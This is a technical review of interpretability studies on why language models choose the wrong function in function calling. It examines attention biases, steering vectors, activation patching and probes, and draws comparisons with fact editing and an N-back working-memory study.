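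A fairer test of the threshold idea would amplify the existing differences in attention without using the correct answer, for example by multiplying all of a head's attention scores by 1.2. If the correct definition already receives the most attention in most failures, and the later layers give that difference too little weight, this should correct many of the failures. The factor would have to stay small because it would also strengthen attention sinks.

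### Do the two interventions correct the same failures?

Chen's other argument is that the attention bias and the steering vector largely correct the same failures, although they act on different parts of the computation. Over all three models, the Jaccard index (the number of failures that both interventions correct, divided by the number that at least one corrects) was 0.865. Chen concludes that both must be acting on the same bottleneck.

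That sounds high, but any two interventions that correct 90.9% of the failures will overlap a great deal. The following arithmetic is not in Chen's paper. Each intervention corrects 180 of 198 failures. If the two were independent, the expected number that both correct would be

180 × 180 / 198 = 163.6

The number of failures corrected by at least one intervention would be 180 + 180 − 163.6 = 196.4, so the Jaccard index would be 163.6 / 196.4 = 0.833. The index can't be much lower than this, because each intervention misses only 18 failures. At least 162 must therefore be corrected by both, which gives a minimum of 162 / 198 = 0.818.

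| | Corrected by both | Corrected by neither | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 162 | 0 | 0.818 |
| Expected from independent interventions | 163.6 | 1.6 | 0.833 |
| Reported by Chen | about 167 | about 5 | 0.865 |
| Largest possible overlap | 180 | 18 | 1 |

The observed overlap exceeds the chance level by three or four failures. Chance alone would produce five or more failures that neither intervention corrects only about 1.4% of the time, so there may be a real association. But the 198 failures include repeats of the same task across models, which makes that percentage too low, and some tasks could be hard to change by any method.

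Of the 18 failures that the attention bias couldn't fix, the steering vector fixed about 13, and the same is true in reverse. If both were repairing the same fault, we would expect them to fail on more of the same cases.

Chen also reports that the index ranges from 0.79 to 0.91 across the individual models. The lowest value must belong to Llama 3.1 8B, because the recovery rates imply an index of at least 0.84 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's index would be about 0.76 if the interventions were independent, so here too the reported value is only slightly higher.

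Chen acknowledges that part of the overlap is mechanical, since both interventions point towards the correct function. The calculation suggests that most of it is mechanical. Weaker interventions would make a better test. If each independently corrected half of the failures, the expected index would be 0.33, so a value of 0.8 or 0.9 would be strong evidence that the same failures respond to both. But those failures might just be near-ties between the correct and wrong functions, which any push in the right direction would reverse.

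### What a successful intervention shows

In interpretability research, a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if activating only that component produces the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives these definitions and the usual tests. Researchers test necessity by removing the component, and sufficiency by copying its activity from a run that contains the relevant information into one that doesn't.

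Chen's results give some evidence of what causes correct choices. Hiding the correct definition reduces the models to guessing, and a strong bias towards it is enough to make them choose it. But the wrong choices are what need explaining, and overriding an error with a strong bias towards the right answer doesn't identify what caused the error.

In the earlier example, attention caused the error because the four decisive heads gave the distractor 30% of their attention and the correct definition only 10%. A bias of 8 would raise the correct definition's share in those heads to 99.7% and cut the distractor's to 0.1%, and the model would presumably recover. It would also recover if its later layers had caused the error, or if the wrong name had won because of its length. The 90.9% could therefore come from any mixture of these causes.

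*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that two things occur together, evidence that changing one changes the other, and answers to a counterfactual question about a particular case. If intervening on a component changes a model's average behaviour, that is evidence of the second kind. It doesn't establish that the component was necessary or that it is the only mechanism, because other routes through the network could produce the same output.

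They make a similar point about steering. A vector that reliably changes what a model does gives the experimenter a "control handle", but it may combine several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. To support a stronger claim, researchers would need to show that the vector works on other kinds of data and affects only what it is meant to.

Testing Chen's account requires knowing whether a particular failure would have occurred if the later layers had weighed the definitions differently and everything before them had stayed the same. Rerunning the same prompt with an attention bias of 8 can't settle this, even if the failure goes away, because the bias changes far more than the suspected fault, including what those layers receive.

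This kind of overstatement is common in the field. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this mostly to loose vocabulary and don't treat the underlying findings as unreliable. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. They ask researchers to list those assumptions and say how the conclusion would change if one of them failed. Chen's main assumption is that an intervention works by repairing whatever went wrong. Two experiments on other tasks show why that needs checking.

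### Edits can work in the wrong place

The clearest warning comes from research on stored facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

The researchers used causal tracing to locate a fact in the model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then copied hidden states from the original run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the probability returned. Layers that restore a lot of it should hold the fact.

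They then edited the weights of a single layer to make the model give a false answer, and repeated this for different layers. Edits did not work best in the layers where tracing found the fact, although they should have if the place of storage mattered. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. In layer 6, edits were even slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there.

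Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can "override" information the model has gathered in others. They treat where a model carries a fact and where best to change it as different questions, and don't conclude that tracing is useless. Their experiments used short factual prompts and permanent changes to weights, so the numbers don't transfer to function calling. By the same logic, though, a bias in the last quarter of the layers could override an error that arose much earlier.

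*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) compared edits in a supposedly important place with edits in random ones. Earlier research had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where it represents truthfulness. With the original editing method, changing those heads made answers more truthful and informative, while changing 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

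The difference between chosen and random heads largely disappeared once Wang and Veitch optimised the edits for each set. Edits to random heads then often worked as well as edits to the chosen ones, and about as well as tuning the model without restricting the changes to particular heads. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time and found five that were just as effective on their own, though none of the five had stood out in the probing test.

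Chen argues that the fault must be in the readout, since changing attention and changing the hidden state both work and the readout is what they have in common. Wang and Veitch's reasoning casts doubt on this inference, because if a strong enough edit works almost anywhere, its success doesn't show where the fault was.

A control with random vectors would help here, but Chen doesn't report one. When Guardieiro and colleagues compared ways of steering Llama 3 8B, random steering scored 82.5% on their jailbreak tasks, higher than any of the methods designed for the purpose. A random vector would probably not lead a model to the correct function name nearly as often as Chen's does, but the control would show how many of the 198 failures are so finely balanced that almost any disturbance changes them.

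### Does manipulating attention answer the 2019 objection?

Chen answers part of the objection by arguing that the paper manipulates attention instead of only observing it. Jain and Wallace found that they could often move attention to different words and leave a classifier's output almost unchanged. In Chen's experiments, manipulating attention changes the output a lot, and in a predictable direction, in ten models. Attention to a function's definition can clearly affect which function the model names.

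Like Chen, Jain and Wallace manipulated attention, so manipulation alone doesn't settle the question. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised Jain and Wallace's altered weights because a trained model might never produce them, and the same criticism applies to Chen. A model that gives one definition over 99% of its attention in nearly every head is in a very unusual state. Its behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to how it responds to ordinary differences of a few percentage points.

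Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily interventions create such states. Suppose all of a model's natural hidden states for some category lie within a circle of radius 1, including one at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. They tested three common methods on real models, and all three moved hidden states away from their natural range.

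These unnatural states can activate parts of the network that play no role in normal use. The output may then match the researcher's prediction for reasons unrelated to the model's usual computation. Grant and colleagues call such behaviour "misleadingly confirmatory". They also stress that an unnatural state is sometimes harmless, depending on the claim. Whether the state is natural hardly matters for the claim that an experimenter can steer function choice through attention, but it matters a great deal for a claim about why the model failed without any intervention.

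Smaller changes would better test that second claim. Chen could measure the share of attention each definition receives in successful calls, then give the correct definition that same share in failed calls. The BFCL tasks that share a list of functions would also be useful here. If restoring a normal amount of attention corrected the failures, too little attention would be a plausible cause. If it didn't, the readout would be a much more likely cause.

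A direct test of the readout would hold every attention weight at its value from a failed call. The experimenter could then replace the output of one late layer's feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately, with its output from a successful call to the same function. If this corrected the name, and the reverse swap made a successful call fail, the result would be evidence that the error arises in the later processing, which none of the oracle interventions can provide. The test would have to use calls that the models write themselves, so that it explains errors they actually make.

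## Does the hidden state hold the correct function before the model answers?

Wu and colleagues reported in a May 2026 preprint that a researcher can often tell from a model's hidden state which function it is about to name, and can change the name by changing that state. Chen cites this as independent support for the view that models have the right answer internally and fail to act on it, but the support is weaker than it looks. On BFCL, instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) wrote the correct function more often than Wu and colleagues could decode it from the hidden state. Wu and colleagues also claim less in their revised version, out by September, than in the one Chen probably read.

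### One vector for each function

Wu and colleagues end the prompt just before the function name and record the hidden state *h* at its last token. They then average it over *n* example requests for a function *f*, usually two or three, and call the result a tool vector:

v_f = (1/n) · Σ_i h(example request *i* for *f*)

To decode a new request, they compare its hidden state with every tool vector and pick the function with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

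cos(h, v_f) = (h · v_f) / (|h| · |v_f|)

To steer the model from function *a* to function *b*, they add a multiple of the difference between the two tool vectors:

h' = h + α · (v_b − v_a)

In the main test, α is 0.7. The edit happens once, after the last layer, just before the model writes the first token of the name.

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, the tool vector for convert_currency is (3, 1) and the one for set_alarm is (1, 3). A new currency request produces the state (3, 1.5). Steering towards set_alarm adds a multiple of (−2, 2):

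| Strength α | New state | Cosine with convert_currency | Cosine with set_alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1.5) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | (2.4, 2.1) | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | (1.6, 2.9) | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Real models also switch over a narrow range. In a small test with 20 pairs of functions, none of the eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters switched at a strength of 0.3, but they switched on 85% to 100% of the pairs at 0.7. (This test checked only the start of the name, which turns out to matter a lot.)

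In one case, Gemma 3 4B received the request "Convert 100 USD to EUR." Without steering, it called the currency function with the right amount and currencies. When steered towards the alarm function, it called that function instead, with the time "10:00 AM", which was not in the request.

The new arguments fit the new function's format because the model writes them after the name. When Wu and colleagues put the new name into the prompt instead of steering, the arguments fit its format about as often. The researchers couldn't steer the arguments directly. They tried to change "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the same function and failed in all 30 trials.

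### How often steering changes the call

The main test uses 15 invented functions, listed by name and parameters without descriptions. That gives 210 ordered pairs of a starting function and a target. Wu and colleagues built the tool vectors from two requests per function and tested them on another request. Steering produced the target's full name in 56% of pairs for Gemma 3 4B, 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 78% for the largest Gemma and Qwen models. Without steering, the models named the target in at most three of the 210 pairs.

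These percentages are less precise than they would be from 210 independent trials, because each request and each target appears in 14 pairs. When Wu and colleagues resampled both the requests and the targets, the 95% intervals widened to about ±20 percentage points. Steering also had less effect on smaller models. Gemma 3 1B switched in 31% of pairs, and the 270-million-parameter Gemma did no better than chance with or without steering.

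Steering worked less well on functions from real interfaces. For these, Wu and colleagues wrote new requests and did not use them to build the tool vectors. The table gives the number of switches in 30 pairs.

| Functions | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench airline | 14 | 19 | 14 |
| tau-bench retail | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| ToolBench, different domains | 9 | 10 | 6 |

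A random vector of the same length produced the target at most once in 30 pairs. This control, which Chen's steering experiment lacks, shows that these switches depend on the direction of the edit rather than on a general disturbance of the hidden state.

Steering worked worst between functions with similar meanings. It never turned send_email into send_message in four trials on each of three models, and it failed completely on ten similar sports functions. These failures matter for explaining wrong choices because the most plausible confusions are between similar functions.

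Similar meaning may not be the whole reason, though, because the names send_email and send_message also start with the same word. The names search_web and lookup_online don't, and steering switched between them in two of four trials on every model, even though their tool vectors were more similar. On 995 requests from MetaTool, each with ten similar functions, steering changed the call 64% to 68% of the time. For the one-third of pairs with the most similar vectors, the rate was still 47% to 57%.

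### Names that start with the same token

An edit after the last layer can directly affect only the next token. No later layer uses the edited state, so the edit can affect the second token of the function name only through the first.

Four of the 15 functions start with "get": get_weather, get_stock_price, get_news and get_directions. If steering makes the model write "get", the model completes the name based on the original request and the list of functions. So steering a currency request towards get_directions might produce get_stock_price.

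This puts a ceiling on the score. The other 11 functions have first tokens of their own, and each can be the target from 14 starting functions, which gives 154 possible switches. From each of those 11 functions, the model always completes "get" in the same way, so it can reach at most one of the four "get" functions. That adds 11. Between two "get" functions, the larger models simply went back to the original name. The most that steering can achieve is then

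154 + 11 = 165 of 210, or 79%

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 14B both reached 163 switches. Across the eight larger models, steering worked on 71% to 99% of pairs when the target function's name had its own first token, but on only 11% to 20% when the name began with "get". After Wu and colleagues renamed the functions so that none shared a first token, switches rose from 119 to 187 in Gemma 3 4B and from 125 to 165 in Llama 3.1 8B.

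They also tried the opposite change, giving every function an anonymous name from tool_00 to tool_14. In tests with descriptions, seven models made 187 to 209 switches with readable names and at most two with anonymous names.

The ToolBench results have the same cause. The test list contains three functions from each domain, and all three start with the same token. Steering Gemma 3 4B produced the right domain in 29 of 30 pairs but the right function in only 12. A vector built from domain averages, which contains no information about the individual function, gave identical output in 88 of 90 pairs across three models. An apparent choice of function at the last layer can therefore be just a choice of its first token.

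### What the revision changed

Wu and colleagues originally reported much higher steering accuracy. Their abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 93% to 100% for models with at least 4 billion parameters. The conclusion of an early version gives 83% to 100%, with Llama 3.1 8B the lowest.

Much of the difference comes from scoring. The early tests counted a switch as successful if the start of the name matched, so get_weather could count as a success when the target was get_directions. The revision requires the full name and also replaces a sample of 30 pairs with all 210, using requests that played no part in the tool vectors. Scoring the 210 pairs under both rules shows how much the rule alone matters:

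| Model | Start of name matches | Full name matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 83% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 88% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 60% |

The revision also changes the interpretation. In the earlier abstract, the causal effect lay mostly along the direction that raises the score of the target's first token, and removing that direction barely changed the choice. This holds after the last layer, but in the revision the result differs in the middle of the network. The earlier abstract also suggested that pretraining forms the representation of the right function and instruction tuning later connects it to the output, but a new comparison with a sentence encoder makes that much less certain. Chen wrote in June 2026, so the support Chen cites probably rests on the earlier abstract's stronger claims.

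### Where in the network the choice forms

Steering can succeed after the last layer without showing how the model decides between functions. The output matrix has one row for each token, and adding that row to the final hidden state directly raises the token's logit. A tool vector that only made "calculate" more likely as the next token would therefore still steer the model.

Wu and colleagues therefore compared the steering direction with this output direction at different depths, using edits of the same length. An edit in the middle layers has to pass through the rest of the network, so a direction that is meaningful only at the output matrix may have little effect there. They also removed the part of the steering direction that directly changes the difference between the two names' scores. The table gives the number of full-name switches out of 210.

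| Model and depth | Steering direction | Steering without the part that changes the name scores | Direction that only raises the target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 61% | 92 | 93 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 119 | 0 | 136 |
| Qwen 3 4B, 69% | 125 | 113 | 45 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 150 | 3 | 165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 52% | 53 | 51 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 125 | 0 | 159 |

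At the last layer, steering works only because it raises the function name's score, and raising that score directly works better. In the middle layers, the tool vectors contain something else that later layers turn into a function name. So part of the choice must exist before the last layer, at least in these three models.

They picked the middle layers because the gap was large there, so this choice could exaggerate the gap. But the steering direction also did better than the output direction when they kept the same layers and tested on the other two requests for each function. For Gemma, the steering direction switched 83 and 87 pairs, compared with 0 and 5 for the output direction.

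Studies of fact editing showed that a successful edit at some depth doesn't prove that the model normally determines its output there. Wu and colleagues used a test closer to normal operation, based on differences that arise naturally between two requests. They took two prompts of equal length that asked for different functions, replaced the last-position hidden state in one with the state from the other, and measured how much of the difference between the two function names' logits carried over.

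In Qwen 3 4B, which has 36 layers, the replacement carried over 14% of the difference at layer 21 and 69% at layer 23. In Gemma 3 4B, the figure rose from 32% at layer 18 to 76% at layer 20. Information about which function to name seems to reach the last position over a few layers, somewhat past the middle of the network.

The steering direction accounts for only part of this information. In Gemma's layer 20, moving the state along that direction alone transferred 35% of the difference, while the rest of the natural change transferred 20%. The figures for Qwen's layer 24 were 52% and 24%. One vector per pair of functions evidently captures much of the choice, but the model also uses information that the vector misses.

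### Heads and feed-forward layers

To test how the information gets to the last position, Wu and colleagues copied the output of single components between matched prompts. They did this separately at the tokens where the two requests differ and at the last token of the prompt. In Gemma's first layer, copying the feed-forward block's output at the request's tokens transferred 34% of the difference in logits. In later layers, attention at the last token had the largest effects, transferring 44% in Gemma's layer 23 and 41% in Qwen's layer 24. The feed-forward blocks in those layers transferred only 2% and 3%.

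This fits a sequence in which early layers process the request, attention then brings the relevant information to the last position, and later layers turn that information into a function name.

Feed-forward blocks also affect which function the model chooses. Attention heads together accounted for 80% to 88% of the total effect, but they far outnumber the feed-forward blocks. The average feed-forward block had about twice the effect of the average head in Gemma and four times in Qwen. The earlier version attributed the choice to a small set of heads. The revised results support that description better for Gemma, whose strongest heads had larger effects than its strongest feed-forward blocks, than for Qwen, where the two were about equal.

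Copying the last feed-forward block from the other prompt moved the logits the wrong way, by 24% in both models. Wu and colleagues traced this to the block's usual effect of lowering the score of the function the model is about to name. The block narrowed that function's lead in 27 of 32 runs for Gemma and 30 of 32 for Qwen.

This is an example of late processing that works against the leading function. If the correct function were only just ahead, the last block could in principle reverse the order, which would be a readout fault of the kind Chen proposes. But the model chose correctly in these cases, and the last block only narrowed the lead. Testing the idea would require checking whether the correct function was ahead just before the last block in calls that the model gets wrong.

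Chen's attention bias worked best in the last quarter of the layers, but in these models much of the information about which function to call reaches the last position well before then. This adds to the doubts about Chen's result. Repeating the replacement test on failed calls would show whether the wrong function is already dominant by those layers.

### Does the model know better than it writes?

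If the hidden state often holds the correct function when a model names another, decoding that state should find the correct function more often than the model writes it. Wu and colleagues compared these two rates on BFCL requests with at least three functions. They built each tool vector from other requests for the same function and decoded the hidden state after the last layer. A base model has been pretrained but not instruction-tuned.

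| Model | Wrote the correct function | Decoding found the correct function |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 1B base | 2% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 3% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B base | 5% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 10% | 82% |

For instruction-tuned models, the kind Chen studied, the result is the opposite of what "knowing better" would predict. Decoding probably misses information that these models have computed, since they must have had it to write the correct name.

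Even with these totals, the hidden state could hold the correct function in some of the calls the model gets wrong. Gemma 3 4B was wrong on about 16 of 200 requests, and decoding was right on about 148. Those 148 could include all 16 failures or none of them. Chen's claim depends on how often decoding finds the correct function when the model calls the wrong one, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that.

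A second comparison makes even successful decoding hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues gave the same requests to BGE-small, a small sentence encoder that turns text into a vector. The encoder received only the request, not the list of functions or anything from the language model. With the same method of using averages of other requests, it identified the correct function 81% of the time, about as often as the best base model's hidden state did.

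Requests for the same function tend to resemble each other. If several earlier requests about buying cinema tickets belong to one function, a new one probably does too. The decoder also receives labelled examples, which the model doesn't have when it answers. Decoding the correct function may therefore show only that the hidden state contains the subject of the request, and that the researcher knows which function usually goes with that subject.

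The results on MetaTool are similar. A linear classifier trained on the model's hidden state found the labelled function in 76% of requests for Gemma 3 4B and 79% for Llama 3.1 8B, four points above each model's own accuracy. These gaps don't show that the hidden state held information the model failed to use, because the sentence encoder, which has no access to Gemma's hidden state, also beat Gemma's own 72%, reaching 75%.

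The hidden state holds more than the subject of the request. Wu and colleagues kept a request fixed and deleted the correct function from the list. In 35 cases across three models, the model then named another listed function. The last-layer state after the deletion predicted that replacement in 22 of these cases, while the state before the deletion predicted it in 7. Since the request was the same, the change in the state must have come from the list.

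They also trained probes on airline conversations from tau-bench, where the functions share a subject. The probes identified the next function from among five to nine options in 61% to 89% of cases, while always guessing the most common function would have been right in at most 57%. The probes worked equally well when the researchers gave the functions anonymous labels and swapped those labels between training and testing.

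However, those probes predict the function that the model is about to call, whether or not it is the correct one. This is good evidence that the hidden state holds the model's choice before the model writes it, but not that it also holds the correct function when that choice is wrong.

### Base models

The gap Chen describes looks much larger in the base models. Llama 3.1 8B base wrote the correct function for 10% of requests, while decoding the hidden state identified it for 82%. Wu and colleagues first took such figures to mean that base models encode the right function before they can express it. But the sentence encoder reached 81%, which weakens this reading because most of the decoded information could have come from the request's subject.

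A base model might also fail because it doesn't know how to start a call, so Wu and colleagues wrote the opening of the call for it. Gemma 3 4B base still named the correct function in only about 1% of cases, so the opening wasn't its main problem. Qwen 3 4B base was right 58% of the time without the opening and 80% with it, so not all base models have this large gap.

Another of their measurements suggests what may be going wrong in Gemma. They applied the model's own output matrix to the last layer's state and compared only the first tokens of the listed functions. The correct function scored highest 49% of the time, against about 29% by chance. Decoding with tool vectors identified it only slightly more often, at 53%. So the model's logits favor the correct function over the others fairly often, and some token that belongs to none of the functions presumably scores higher when the model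 writes freely.

Constrained scoring had the opposite effect in Chen's experiments, where limiting the model to listed names made it look worse. In both cases, the apparent gap between knowledge and action depends heavily on which outputs the experimenter allows.

Some evidence still suggests that instruction tuning mainly changes how the information reaches the output. In Gemma 3 4B's middle layers, tool vectors swapped between the instruction-tuned and base models kept 78% to 93% of the accuracy achieved with each model's own vectors. At the last layer, vectors from the instruction-tuned model kept only 54% of the accuracy on the base model. The two models seem to represent requests similarly until late in the network, but they would also do so if the information they shared were only about the request's subject.

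### Wrong tokens stay uncertain

Another way to look for the correct answer inside the model is to follow its predictions from layer to layer. Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTR*, applied the output matrix to the hidden state after each layer, which gives a provisional probability for every possible next token. They then measured how spread out these probabilities were, using normalized entropy:

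uncertainty = −Σ_i p_i · log p_i / log N

*N* is the number of tokens in the comparison. The result is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 if all *N* tokens are equally likely. With four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92.

In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, uncertainty started high for both right and wrong tokens. It fell sharply through the layers for right tokens but stayed high for wrong ones. Duan and colleagues saw a similar trend in two 3-billion-parameter models. Brackets and other fixed parts of a call settled quickly, and the errors were mostly in function names and argument values.

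The difference between right and wrong tokens appears in the late layers, which is consistent with Chen, but its cause could be earlier. Unclear or missing information from the definitions would also leave the model uncertain through the final layers.

The error in the paper's detailed example is a wrong argument value, not a wrong function. A customer wants to check on a complaint, and the model calls answer_question, which passes questions to a human agent, but sets the urgency to "high" instead of the default "medium". The wrong token has the highest probability at every layer, though its lead is small at the end. This case therefore doesn't suggest that the model had the right answer and lost it before the output.

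Duan and colleagues suggest that the model relies too much on recent text and loses touch with the function definitions. Their repair therefore puts information from the definitions back into the late layers. When uncertainty passes a threshold in the last fifth of the network, their method takes the embeddings of all the tokens in the function list, which are the vectors that represent them before the first layer. It averages these with more weight on tokens similar to the current state, and mixes the average *r* into the output *y* of the feed-forward block:

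y' = (1 − α) · y + α · r

Unlike Chen's interventions, this doesn't require knowing the correct function. It reduced failed calls by 2% to 9% on BFCL and two other tests, counting errors in arguments as well as in names. We can infer little from this small gain about whether the late layers lack only a reminder of the definitions, or how much that missing information matters, because an average of token embeddings is a crude reminder. Averaging doesn't preserve word order, and it can easily mix the correct function's description with those of its distractors.

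## Does the same gap appear in other decisions?

Language models show a similar gap in a memory task, where the relevant attention heads usually attend to the right item even when the model misses a match. The evidence is weaker for a gap in deciding whether to call a function at all, because the size of that gap depends on how researchers measure what a model recognises. Neither result directly explains why a model picks the wrong function from a list, but researchers have already run some of the tests on the memory task that are still needed for the failures Chen describes.

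### Finding a letter and using it

N-back is a standard test of working memory. People see letters one at a time and report whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. With N = 2, the sequence "t, r, t" ends in a match, but "t, r, r" doesn't, because its last letter matches the letter one position earlier instead of two. That earlier "r" is called a lure.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) ran this test on 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three solved examples and a test sequence of 24 letters with four lures. The prompt also showed the right answers to the earlier letters, so one mistake couldn't lead to others.

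The models could attend to every earlier letter, but they still got worse as N grew, as people do. Gong measured this with d', which compares the hit rate (matches the model reports) with the false-alarm rate (non-matches it reports as matches):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 23% give a d' of 0.88 + 0.74 = 1.62, and equal rates give 0. The median d' fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, the models reported a match for 79% of lures next to the target position, but for 4% of other non-matches.

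These errors have two explanations, which resemble the attention and readout accounts of function choice. Attention may be too imprecise and land partly on the letter next to the target. Or it may land on the target, but the other letters interfere with the decision.

To find the relevant heads, Gong used activation patching on pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter and therefore in the right answer. A single head usually dominated, and at N = 2 it accounted for 16% to 73% of the difference between the runs, depending on the model. Gong then measured attention in the five most important heads, which avoids averaging over heads that don't affect the choice.

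### Where the heads look when the model is wrong

The heads count as finding the target if they attend to its line in the prompt at least as much as to the lines just before and after it. The table gives the median share of cases at N = 2, 3 and 4.

| Model's answer | Heads found the target |
|---|---|
| Correctly reported match | 88–91% |
| Missed match | 84–93% |
| Correctly rejected non-match | about 25% |
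| False alarm to a lure | 4–9% |

The heads attended elsewhere on only 7% to 16% of missed matches, about as often as when the model answered correctly, so attending to the wrong place can't explain most of the misses. Chen's results don't allow this comparison because they don't include the rate for correct answers.

Some models were far from the medians. In Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model, the heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was 14% at N = 2 but 45% at N = 3. Larger models seem to spread the task over more heads, so the top five heads may no longer show where the model gets its information. Gong left GPT-2 Large out of the medians because its top heads attended to none of the three lines.

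Heads can attend to the target and still pass on the wrong information. Gong trained a classifier to decode the answer from the heads' outputs. On 41% to 57% of misses, those outputs already pointed to the wrong answer, although attention was on the target. On another 27% to 43%, they pointed to the right answer and later layers lost it. Gong counts both groups as readout failures, but only the second clearly matches the fault Chen proposes, because in the first the information was already wrong when it reached the later layers.

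On 91% to 96% of false alarms, by contrast, a neighbouring line got more attention than the target. Gong argues that this happens because these heads search for the current letter, which on a lure trial is at the lure, rather than because attention is imprecise. To avoid the error, the model must also use the letter's position.

A linear probe shows that the position is available in the model's hidden state. At the best layer, the probe separated true matches from lures with an AUROC of 1.00 at N = 2 and 0.98 at N = 3, while the model's own preference for "match" reached only 0.63 and 0.58. The probe also correctly identified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches at N = 2, and 86% at N = 3.

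This is much better evidence of unused information than Wu and colleagues' decoding of function choice. Random letters have no subject matter from which a probe could infer the answer, and the probe performed at chance on the model's input, so the model's layers must have computed the position. But the information fades towards the output, so some of it may be gone before the model produces its answer.

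### Sharper attention and weaker distractors

Gong tested the two explanations by changing the models' internal state. To sharpen attention, Gong divided the attention scores of the top three heads by a temperature τ below 1. A weight a_j then becomes

a'_j = a_j^(1/τ) / Σ_i a_i^(1/τ)

With τ = 0.67, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 become 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14.

To weaken the distractors, Gong found the part of the hidden state that encodes which letter is at a position, then removed half of it in every layer for every earlier letter except the target. The first two results below, and the two on random content and the target's letter, are mainly for comparison.

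| Intervention | Median change in d' |
|---|---|
| Replace the top ten heads' outputs with their averages | −0.93 |
| Flatten the top three heads' attention (τ = 2) | −0.32 |
| Sharpen the top three heads' attention (τ = 0.67) | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Remove random content of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content | −1.54 |

A simple model of the decision explains why removing distractor content should help. If *S* is the signal from the target, β is the average push from distractors, σ_D and σ_z are the noise from distractors and from everything else, and *r* is the share of distractor content removed, then

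d' = (S + (1 − r)·β) / √((1 − r)²·σ_D² + σ_z²)

Lures make β negative because they push non-matches towards "match". With S = 3, β = −1 and both noise terms equal to 1, the formula gives a d' of 1.41 with no distractor content removed, 2.24 with half removed and 3 with all of it removed. Sharpening three heads affects only the distractor content that those heads contribute. The formula doesn't fit every result, since removing all the distractor content raised the real models' d' by a median of 0.46, less than removing half did.

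The gain of 0.60 also doesn't isolate the readout as well as it seems to. At N = 2 and 3, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate only rose from 81% to 83%. By the formula for d', almost 90% of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The intervention hardly reduced the misses, where attention was already on the target. Gong reset the threshold for answering "match" after each intervention, and a different threshold would divide the gain differently between hits and false alarms. Removing a lure's letter may also stop the heads from finding the lure, since they search by letter. Measuring attention again after the removal would show how much of the improvement came from this.

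Small transformers that Gong trained from scratch show more directly why finding an item isn't enough. One-layer models with attention fixed on the current letter and the target had a d' of almost zero, because a weighted sum of two letters can't show whether they are equal, however precisely attention locates them. Two-layer models with learned position codes reached a d' of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N, because a later step could compare the two letters.

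### How this compares with choosing a function

More precise attention hardly helps in N-back, as expected if the fault is in readout. Chen's large attention boost corrects most of the constrained failures, which fits a readout fault less clearly. The interventions are so different that these results don't contradict each other.

Suppose one head gives the correct definition 6% of its attention and a distractor 5%, a ratio of 1.2. Sharpening with τ = 0.67 raises the ratio to about 1.3, while Chen's boost raises it to almost 3,600. Sharpening also doesn't use information about which function is correct, so when a head attends most to a lure, the lure gains even more weight. Sharpening therefore can't correct the many false alarms where this happens. Chen's boost always favours the correct function, and it acts on every head and layer, while sharpening acts on three heads.

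Gong's removal of distractor content is therefore closer to Chen's boost. Both require the experimenter to know which item is right, and both suppress its competitors throughout the network. Their success shows that the models do better with less competition, but this could be because their later layers are faulty or because they gathered too little information from the right item.

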